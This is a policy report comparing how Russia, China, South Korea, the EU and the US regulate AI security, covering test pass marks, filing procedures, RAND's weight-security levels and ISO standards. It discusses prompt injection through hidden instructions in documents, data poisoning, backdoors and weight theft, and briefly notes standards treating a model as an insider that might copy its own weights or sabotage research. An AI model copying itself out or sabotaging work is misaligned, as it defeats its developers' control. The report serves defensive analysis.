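### Doubts about certifying a statistical model

Certification of ordinary products usually relies on tests with a definite result. A firewall either blocks a forbidden connection or lets it through, and repeating the test gives the same result, whereas a language model may answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Los considers AI certification inevitable but thinks it is unclear whether it should be voluntary or, in his phrase, "voluntary-compulsory". He finds most existing work on AI quality declarative and too focused on the internal workings of models, and calls for ways to measure their output.

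With two colleagues at the Russian State University for the Humanities, he therefore treats the model as a black box. Los, Tyshuk and Shevtsova, in *Инструментальные средства сертификации текстовых моделей искусственного интеллекта по требованиям безопасности*, define certification as a procedure for estimating a model's security from its right and wrong answers alone. The assessor puts *M* questions with known answers to the model. If the share of correct answers is *p̂*, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is

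*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*M*)

With 90 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. With 900 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 88.1% and 91.9%. A regulator could use these intervals to set a fair pass mark. If the whole interval had to lie above 90%, a model would need 95 correct answers out of 100, or 918 out of 1,000. The longer test would fail fewer models that deserve to pass.

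Other versions adapt the test to the model's use. In the "subject-oriented" method, the assessor divides the questions by field, such as economics or information security, and counts an answer as correct if it means the same as the reference answer. A combined method puts these counts into the formula above. Los lists several unsolved problems, including how to compare meanings automatically, how to keep the reference answers up to date and how to show that the results are statistically homogeneous. They would not be homogeneous if the model did much better in one field than in another.

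Los's last method needs no reference answers, because assessors look for visible defects in the model's output. In his example of 10,000 outputs, 5.5% have one defect, 5.0% have another and 10% have at least one of the two. Los says the main difficulty is proving that the defects are independent. He treats the two in his example as independent, but independent defects would occur together in about 28 outputs, and in his table they do so in 50.

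All of these methods measure how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions, which concerns quality more than security. The formula also fails when the assistant resists every attack in a test. If none of 300 hidden instructions deceives it, *p̂* is 1 and the interval has no width, as if the assistant were certainly perfect. Los warns that the formula needs at least five wrong answers, so a security assessor would need the separate calculation for zero successes, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 1%.

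The methods are better suited to paragraph 61 of Order 117. The loan agency has to define what counts as an unusual number of unreliable answers, which requires a good estimate of the normal number and its margin of error. For certification, an assessor would have to add red-teaming and examine the system around the model. Attestation already covers that system, so Russia could test the assistant's permissions during attestation without first deciding how to certify a language model.

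## China: security assessment and filing before public launch

China reviews generative AI services before they reach the public, including those of private companies, whereas Russia certifies security products and attests individual state systems. Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The regulation requires a security assessment and a filing from anyone whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or do.

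The regulation covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, finds that the filing duty generally applies to all public chatbots and image generators. Some people in the industry said the duty could also reach products meant only for business customers.

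If the invented bank were Chinese, its credit-scoring model would fall outside these rules because it generates no content. The assistant would probably be exempt too, because it is an internal tool. But a chatbot on the bank's website that answered customers' questions about loans would be a public service, and the bank would probably have to file or register it.

The chatbot, which can only produce text, would therefore get an official review, while the assistant, which can search customer records and send email, would not. The filing duty depends on a system's audience, even though the system's capabilities mostly determine how much damage prompt injection can cause.

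### From application to filing number

A public service that directly calls a model already on file, for example through the developer's programming interface, only needs to register with the local cyberspace office. Other public services need the full filing, which ends with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The bank's chatbot would probably need the full filing if it ran on the language model that the bank had downloaded and fine-tuned.

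A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the full procedure:

1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial cyberspace office.
2. It assesses its own service, writes the documents and prepares test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If it finds problems, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits them again.
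4. The CAC reviews the documents and carries out its own technical review. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start again.

The filing documents include the assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. Registration doesn't require the assessment report. The company must provide some test accounts with its extra moderation on and some with it off, so reviewers can see how the model behaves without it.

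*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, allows a company to assess itself or hire an outside agency. The assessment report must state, with evidence, whether the service conforms to each provision, does not conform, or falls outside it. A company that uses a different measure must prove that the measure works equally well. For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report.

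Scholars disagree over whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators treat filing more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model satisfies them. The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan's view. Companies usually file first with an older register of algorithms, which began in 2022 with recommendation systems. That filing is largely a formality and can be made up to ten working days after launch.

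The CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so registrations more than doubled in ten months. Foreign companies also file. According to a headline listed with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

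These totals don't show how strict the review is, because the government publishes only successful filings. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can keep adjusting its model and trying again. Some companies may be stuck in that cycle for a long time.

Many other companies may not know that they need to file. 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, write that businesses adding a language model to customer service or marketing often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight away. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Given the number of removals, content seems to have been a major concern of the campaign.

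### Samples, question banks and pass marks

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is meant to support filing, registration and testing. It keeps the main pass marks of TC260-003 but gives most of them less formal weight. Two limits are in the main text: a provider must not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The other figures, including all the sample sizes, were requirements in the 2024 document but are now in an appendix "for reference".

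An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern political and other prohibited content, nine discrimination, five commercial violations, and seven other people's rights. The other two, which apply to services such as medical or financial information, are seriously inaccurate content and useless content.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
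| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

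The provider builds its own question banks. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The two banks on refusals must have 500 questions each. One of them contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. The provider must update the banks at least monthly.

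Suppose the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on 60,000 old customer messages. People check 4,000 and find prohibited content in 150, so 96.25% are acceptable and the data passes. Software then checks 6,000 messages, and the data passes again if no more than 120 are flagged. Software that detects only half of the bad messages will flag about 113, so the data will pass, but software that detects 80% will flag about 180, and the same data will fail. The bank therefore has a reason to use the weaker software unless the reviewers check the software too.

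Next, the assessors put 1,000 questions to the chatbot. With 93 unacceptable answers it would pass at 90.7%, and with 108 it would fail at 89.2%. Chance could easily explain the difference. A model that would give acceptable answers 89% of the time overall would pass about one test in six, assuming the questions came from a very large bank. If the provider took four separate samples and reported the best, its chance of passing would be about one in two.

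The 90% requirement applies to the model's original answers, before any filter changes them. This makes the test stricter than one applied to the finished service, which can also block bad answers. Reviewers therefore need accounts without those filters.

### Two meanings of "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. The official English title of GB/T 45654 uses "security", but its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. The pass marks reflect this emphasis, since all six tests in the table measure content, while for attacks assessors mostly review documents.

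| Requirement aimed at attacks | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any that turn up | A technical method, and records of its use |
| Audit the code and development frameworks for vulnerabilities | Written rules, audit records and records of fixes |
| Monitor inputs to prevent injection, data theft and adversarial attacks | A monitoring system, a way to detect attacks, and logs |
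| Separate the training environment from the one that runs the model | Physical or logical separation |

Content risks and attacks overlap somewhat. An answer that reveals another customer's personal information contains one of the 31 risks, whether the data leaked by accident or an attacker extracted it. But the pass mark gives all the risks equal weight. If the bank's 2,000 test questions included the minimum of 20 on personal information, about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. The chatbot could leak personal data in all ten answers and still score 99%.

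### Poisoning, backdoors, theft and injection

Sampling the training data would rarely find deliberate poisoning, because a random sample of 4,000 items would almost never include one of a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions. A software check of 10% of the data would almost certainly cover some of them, but software that looks for prohibited content could miss them, because a poisoned document doesn't have to contain any.

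Other provisions help more. Providers must keep records of where they collected data, which makes it easier to trace poisoned material after someone reports it. Within a task, the same person cannot both label data and review the labels, so a single dishonest labeller has less chance of planting a backdoor. But the bank can apply these rules only to its own fine-tuning data, because it has no access to the downloaded model's original training data. TC260-003 addressed this problem by requiring anyone who built on another company's foundation model to use one already on file, but GB/T 45654 has no such clause.

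The 2025 standard adds a duty to look for backdoors. This is welcome, but a record of the search is weak evidence that there is no backdoor. The standard suggests fine-tuning as one remedy, although some backdoors survive it.

The 2024 version lists injection with distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests, and cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages. That suggests the drafters had conventional attacks in mind. The 2025 version lists it with data theft and adversarial attacks, which makes prompt injection the more natural reading, but the standard doesn't define the term. It also sets no limits on a model's access to other systems, so the bank could meet this requirement with a monitoring system and logs even if its chatbot could open every customer's file.

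Three companion standards cover particular parts of the system. GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. GB/T 45674 (State Administration for Market Regulation and China National Standardization Administration, *Cybersecurity technology*, 2025) covers labelling and took effect on the same day as the main standard. GB/T 45958 (also titled *Cybersecurity technology*, 2025) is a security framework for AI computing platforms. The main standard's only measures against theft are the monitoring and the separate environments. It has no specific requirement to protect model weights, so that protection has to come from rules on the infrastructure.

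TC260-003 also required providers to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power. This requirement focused on whether supplies would continue rather than whether someone had tampered with them. The 2025 standard omits this clause as well.

### Graded protection and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Besides filing, providers must meet China's separate rules on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to TC260. The most important of these for ordinary computers and networks is the graded protection scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law has required since 2017.

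Under this scheme, an operator places each system in one of five levels according to how much harm an incident could do to individuals, public order or national security. It registers systems at level 2 and above with the police. At level 3 and above, an approved outside body tests the system regularly, normally once a year at level 3. A bank's lending system would probably be level 3.

The graded protection scheme partly makes up for the narrow scope of the filing rules, because it covers the bank's internal assistant and scoring model as parts of the lending system. An outside tester would check passwords, access rights and logs, and could find that an intruder could copy the weights file. However, the scheme's 2019 baseline standard adds requirements for cloud services, mobile devices, connected objects and industrial control systems, and none for AI models. A payslip with hidden instructions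 could get past both regimes, because the filing rules don't apply to the assistant and the graded protection test wasn't designed to look for this attack.

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force in January 2026. Merits & Tree's bulletin for that month describes it as laying a foundation for AI governance. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These government tasks add no technical requirements for the bank. The law's higher fines may matter more in practice, because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties. Where existing laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

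### What a pass mark achieves

Numerical pass marks give companies in Guangzhou and Beijing the same target, and an official who rejects a model can point to a figure. The EU's "appropriate" level of security gives a small company much less guidance. The two tests on refusals are well designed because they measure whether a model is safe and still useful.

The numbers depend partly on the assessor's judgement. An assessor has to decide whether an answer "harms the national image" or merely criticises a policy, and two assessors could disagree about enough answers in a sample of 1,000, perhaps dozens, to turn a pass into a fail.

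Providers can also prepare for a fixed question bank. GB/T 45654 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This is a sensible way to train a model, but if the assessment uses the same questions, the result is a poor measure of the model's behaviour. The standard doesn't require providers to keep training and assessment questions separate. Suppose after such training a provider's chatbot answers 98% of the familiar questions acceptably but only 85% of new ones. It would easily pass on its own question bank and fail on an unfamiliar one. Monthly updates would hardly change this, because the standard doesn't specify how many questions must be new. If the provider replaced 5% of them, the expected score would fall only from 98% to about 97%.

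The official tests reduce this problem because the authorities don't publish them. But a company that fails, adjusts its model and tries again learns a little about the tests each time. Reviewers could prevent this by using new questions in every round.

A 90% pass mark would be much too low for attacks. If one in ten of the bank's applicants used a malicious payslip template, that mark would allow 200 false income figures a year. A higher mark wouldn't be enough either, because an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the test left out.

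### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes broad duties without setting pass marks. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans. The hypothetical bank's scoring model would therefore be covered there, although it needs no filing in China.

The Act requires those responsible for high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records of these measures. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

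Because the Act doesn't name data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, a bank could leave attacks out of its risk management plan and cover only unfair decisions and system failures, though a careful bank would include them. A Chinese provider at least has to show that it looked for backdoors and monitored its inputs.

Companies decide for themselves whether their system is high-impact, although they can ask the ministry to confirm. No official has to test the system before launch. The Act encourages but does not require outside certification of high-impact AI, and the ministry can investigate suspected violations and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The money a bank could lose to a dishonest broker gives it a much stronger reason to test its scoring model than the fine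 does.

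## Protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft

If a broker tricked the invented bank's scoring model, the bank could take the model out of service, retrain it and perhaps recover some of the money. The developer of a leading language model has no such remedy after someone copies its weights, because the thief needs only one copy and can keep using it after the developer has closed the security gap that let them in.

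A thief who runs a stolen model also escapes the safeguards around the company's online service, where the company can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests are part of the weights, so the thief copies them too, but can remove them by fine-tuning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out such safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model at scale.

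A low success rate is less reassuring for weight theft than for other attacks. A bank can tolerate a hidden instruction that works once in 100 attempts if each success causes only one bad loan. But 100 independent attempts at weight theft, each with a 1% chance of success, would give thieves a 63% chance of getting the whole model.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one, because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and an estimate of less than half a cent for generating 1,000 tokens with such a model.

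### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking outdated software to bribing an employee, and estimates which attackers could carry out each. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

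| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Login with a second factor; access logs; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a record of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; several people's approval for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
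| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; formal checks of key hardware; eight independent layers |

Confidential computing uses special processor features to protect data while the processor is working on it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

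Limits on the rate of output slow theft because the weights file is so large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. A connection that slow could still carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second to customers.

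The experts argued heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems, since a service that only sends out text needs little bandwidth, but training a model across several data centres constantly moves huge amounts of data. A thief could also compress the weights to reduce the amount of data to transfer, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat.

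RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A developer could keep its main copy of the weights in an isolated vault and still lose the model through a copy a researcher made for an experiment. Insiders are a particular problem at SL2 because its threat model excludes them, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. An assessor could therefore check a claim of SL2 with some confidence, but would have to rely partly on guesses about secret capabilities to check a claim of SL5.

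### Work on the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a national programme to achieve SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a separate project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, are working on a technical standard.

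The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the American catalogue of security controls. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, which a company has to plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. For example, it calls for physical limits on how much data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, and for encryption devices from two different suppliers on links between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

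The standard also treats the AI model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Most of the official threat lists have no entry for this.

It is unclear whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, or how a company could train one model at several sites if it had to move large amounts of data between them on physical media. The first version covers only what takes longest to prepare, so a company that met all 43 controls would still not reach SL5.

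Protecting the weights may not be enough to protect a developer's lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods that developers use to improve their models. These methods are harder to protect than a file because some can be explained in a short conversation. Using them also requires data and a great deal of computing power, so a state would gain much more from them than an ordinary criminal would.

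### What companies are known to meet

Very little is public about which security levels AI companies meet. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that nobody had publicly stated the companies' levels. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. RAND is a little more optimistic in its 2026 study, which suggests that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, since these resemble ordinary good practice in the industry.

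Some companies state which attackers they want to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's "ASL-3" standard, which is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic also said it expected more capable models to need a higher standard that protects against theft by states. These statements of intent don't show whether an expert team tried to steal the weights and failed.

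The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that security varied between developers and that some had made no public commitments. It found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND knows of one leading model whose weights leaked irreversibly, and possibly a second, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

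The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years, and officials told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of major state operations. A company also still has its own copy of any stolen weights, so nothing is visibly missing.

### Legal duties with no fixed level

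None of the main laws on the most capable models requires developers to reach SL3, SL4 or any other defined level. Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to protect the weights. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty is separate from those for high-risk systems such as the bank's, but "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in Article 15.

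The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail to the Act's duties for these models. Providers can follow the code or show in other ways that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code covers a model's whole life and aims to prevent unauthorised release and access as well as theft.

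Under the code, each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects. The controls depend on this goal, but ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists some that every signatory needs, such as protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insider threats. The code's provisions on insiders also cover a model that copies itself to outside systems or carries out sabotage.

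The code sets a rough minimum. SL3 should stop criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, so a company that planned only for amateurs would not meet the code. But the code does not specify how strong or well funded these attackers are. One company could plan for a careless engineer and another for a criminal gang with a bribed administrator, and both could say that their goal covered insiders.

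The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of their most capable models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers at SL2 and SL4 could therefore both comply.

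New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who decides the level of security? | Outside check |
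|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Yes | The provider at first; the Commission can disagree | Enforcement by the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Optional | The company, but it must plan for insiders and non-state attackers | The Commission, as part of enforcing Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company, which must publish and implement its framework | State enforcement; no regular audit |
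| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The company, which must publish its framework | State enforcement; no regular audit |
| Illinois law | From January 2027 | The company, which must publish its framework | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |

Publication helps if the framework is specific. Suppose one developer writes that it protects its weights with "industry-leading measures", and another writes that at most 40 people can read them and that two must approve every copy. An auditor could check the second promise in a day from the access list and a sample of approvals, but the first is so vague that the auditor could almost never show it had been broken. An annual audit could therefore favour the vaguer company unless the auditor also judges whether the promise is good enough.

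A more definite American requirement may come from the defence department's planned framework for its AI suppliers, which must cover model weights but has no deadline.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord on the safety of the most capable models. SpaceX signed through its AI business, xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

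Each company promises four layers of checks, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
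4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also aim to meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a company could meet the December deadline for the auditor by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

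The accord may do little to prevent theft of the weights. Its controls concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems. The text that Webindia123 reproduces does not mention protecting the weights. A control that stops a model from reaching outside computers would also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, but it would not stop an employee from taking the weights on a storage device. The companies could include weight security in the minimum standards they write, and an auditor could then check it.

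Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement for independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. The accord as reported does not require the auditor to have accreditation or particular skills. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and an ordinary audit firm that reviews documents would not qualify.

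### What strong security costs

Security at the higher levels slows down research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a model cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people can access its weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, shows why the cut would hurt research. Many teams are needed to collect data, train a model and refine it, so many people end up with access.

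A secure interface can reduce this conflict. A researcher who wants to compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning needs to send it questions and start training runs, but doesn't need to download the weights. Some research on how a model works inside needs detailed access to its parameters, including work meant to make models safer. The developer could let these researchers run approved programs where the weights are stored and take away only small results. This would be slower, and someone would have to review the programs.

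SL5 requires larger compromises. RAND would have a company put security ahead of availability, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A developer that did this alone would risk falling behind its competitors, which is the best argument for requiring the same level of all of them. The developer's own interest is not enough to justify these measures either, because other people would bear most of the harm if criminals used a stolen model.

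Very strict security can also keep out the people who should check it. In a threat model, outside auditors and academic researchers count as additional insiders, and a developer can't publish the full details of its defences without helping attackers. Auditors could work on the company's premises, through the same restricted interface as its staff, and publish their conclusions without the details. The public would then know at least which attackers the defences were tested against, which is more than most companies disclose now.

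A uniform SL5 requirement would make little sense today, since nobody knows how to meet it and many models don't need it. A more practical rule would require developers of the most capable models to state their security level on a common scale and have an outside team try to steal the weights. Regulators could then raise the minimum level as models become more dangerous. This gradual approach doesn't work for the controls with the longest lead times, because a company that waits for the requirement before designing its building will be several years late.

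### Openly released weights

Many developers, including the one whose language model runs the invented bank's assistant, publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND's study leaves such models out because guarding one copy of a public file does not stop anyone from getting the weights. The bank still has to protect itself against altered files and backdoors, and keep its own fine-tuned version secret.

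Deliberately releasing a model's weights has the same technical consequences as theft. Nobody can take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. But the developer can first compare the benefits of release, such as cheaper access and independent research, with the danger. RAND suggests that developers base the release decision on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

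The EU and the United States treat open models differently. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The duty to guard a model can therefore lapse when somebody else publishes the weights of a more capable one. In the United States, the voluntary federal framework for testing the most capable models excludes open-weight models, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*.

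Open releases also limit what protection against theft can achieve. If an equally capable open model appears nine months after a closed one, even perfect security for the closed model keeps its capabilities from criminals for only nine months. That delay may still be valuable if others use it to fix the software flaws that the model could find. But a government that required SL4 for closed models and had no policy on open releases would impose a heavy burden to gain a delay whose length it did not control.

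## How the AI requirements compare with international software security standards

Protecting a weights file is largely ordinary computer security, and international standards for that existed long before anyone regulated AI. The hypothetical bank is probably already certified to one of them, ISO/IEC 27001. How much that certificate shows about the security of the credit-scoring model and the document-reading assistant depends on what the auditors examined.

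### What each standard examines

| Standard | What an assessor examines | What a certificate means |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's security management | The organisation manages its information risks within the scope it chose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | It has policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI systems |
| Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) | One version of a product in one configuration | The product meets the requirements in its own security target |
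| IEC 62443 | An industrial component, a whole control system or a developer's process | It meets the requirements of the relevant part, often at a stated security level |
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, with SP 800-218A for generative AI | A developer's practices | NIST issues no certificate |
| GOST R 56939-2024 | A developer's processes | The developer follows Russia's rules for secure development |
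| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nothing, because it is guidance | There is no certificate |

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify omitting any. But the organisation also chooses the scope, so the bank could have its data centre certified without including the team that trains the scoring model. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, names the standard as a technical reference that already applies to AI systems.

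ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI and adds duties such as assessing a system's effects on people. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it covers the organisation. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not amount to compliance with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems.

The Common Criteria are much closer to a product test. The developer writes a security target, a document that lists what the product must do and under what assumptions, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against it. For common types of product, such as firewalls, a protection profile supplies a ready-made set of requirements. Many countries also grade evaluations from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence, but according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*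 (2022), two products at the same level can have different security features.

Drawing on his work as an evaluator, Patel (2026) writes in *SoK* that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, and excludes any feature outside the boundary the developer drew. A product can therefore be certified even if nobody examined the features customers use most.

IEC 62443 is for industrial systems, such as those in power stations and waterworks. Its four security levels are based on the kind of attacker a system should withstand, from someone who breaks a rule by accident to a skilled group with large resources. Operators divide a plant into zones and control the connections between them, which would suit AI rather well. For example, a water company that used a model to adjust its pumps could put the model in a separate zone and let only pump speeds within a safe range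 leave it, so that an attacker who took over the model could waste electricity but not burst a pipe.

NIST's framework describes good practice in building software, such as reviewing code and responding to reported flaws. SP 800-218A, from 2024, adapts it to generative AI and the most capable general-purpose models. Its additions include checking the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use. It covers developing models but not operating them, so it would help the developer of the bank's language model more than the bank.

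GOST R 56939-2024, the Russian counterpart, took effect in December 2024. It sets out 25 processes, including threat modelling, automatic analysis of source code and fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs. FSTEC can certify a developer's processes against the standard. These processes work well for the program that runs a model, where a malformed input may cause a crash, but less well for inputs that are well formed and misleading, such as a broker's false loan application.

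ISO/IEC 27090 is the newest of these standards and the only one devoted to attacks on AI. It was published on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. For each threat, the standard has about a page describing the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it.

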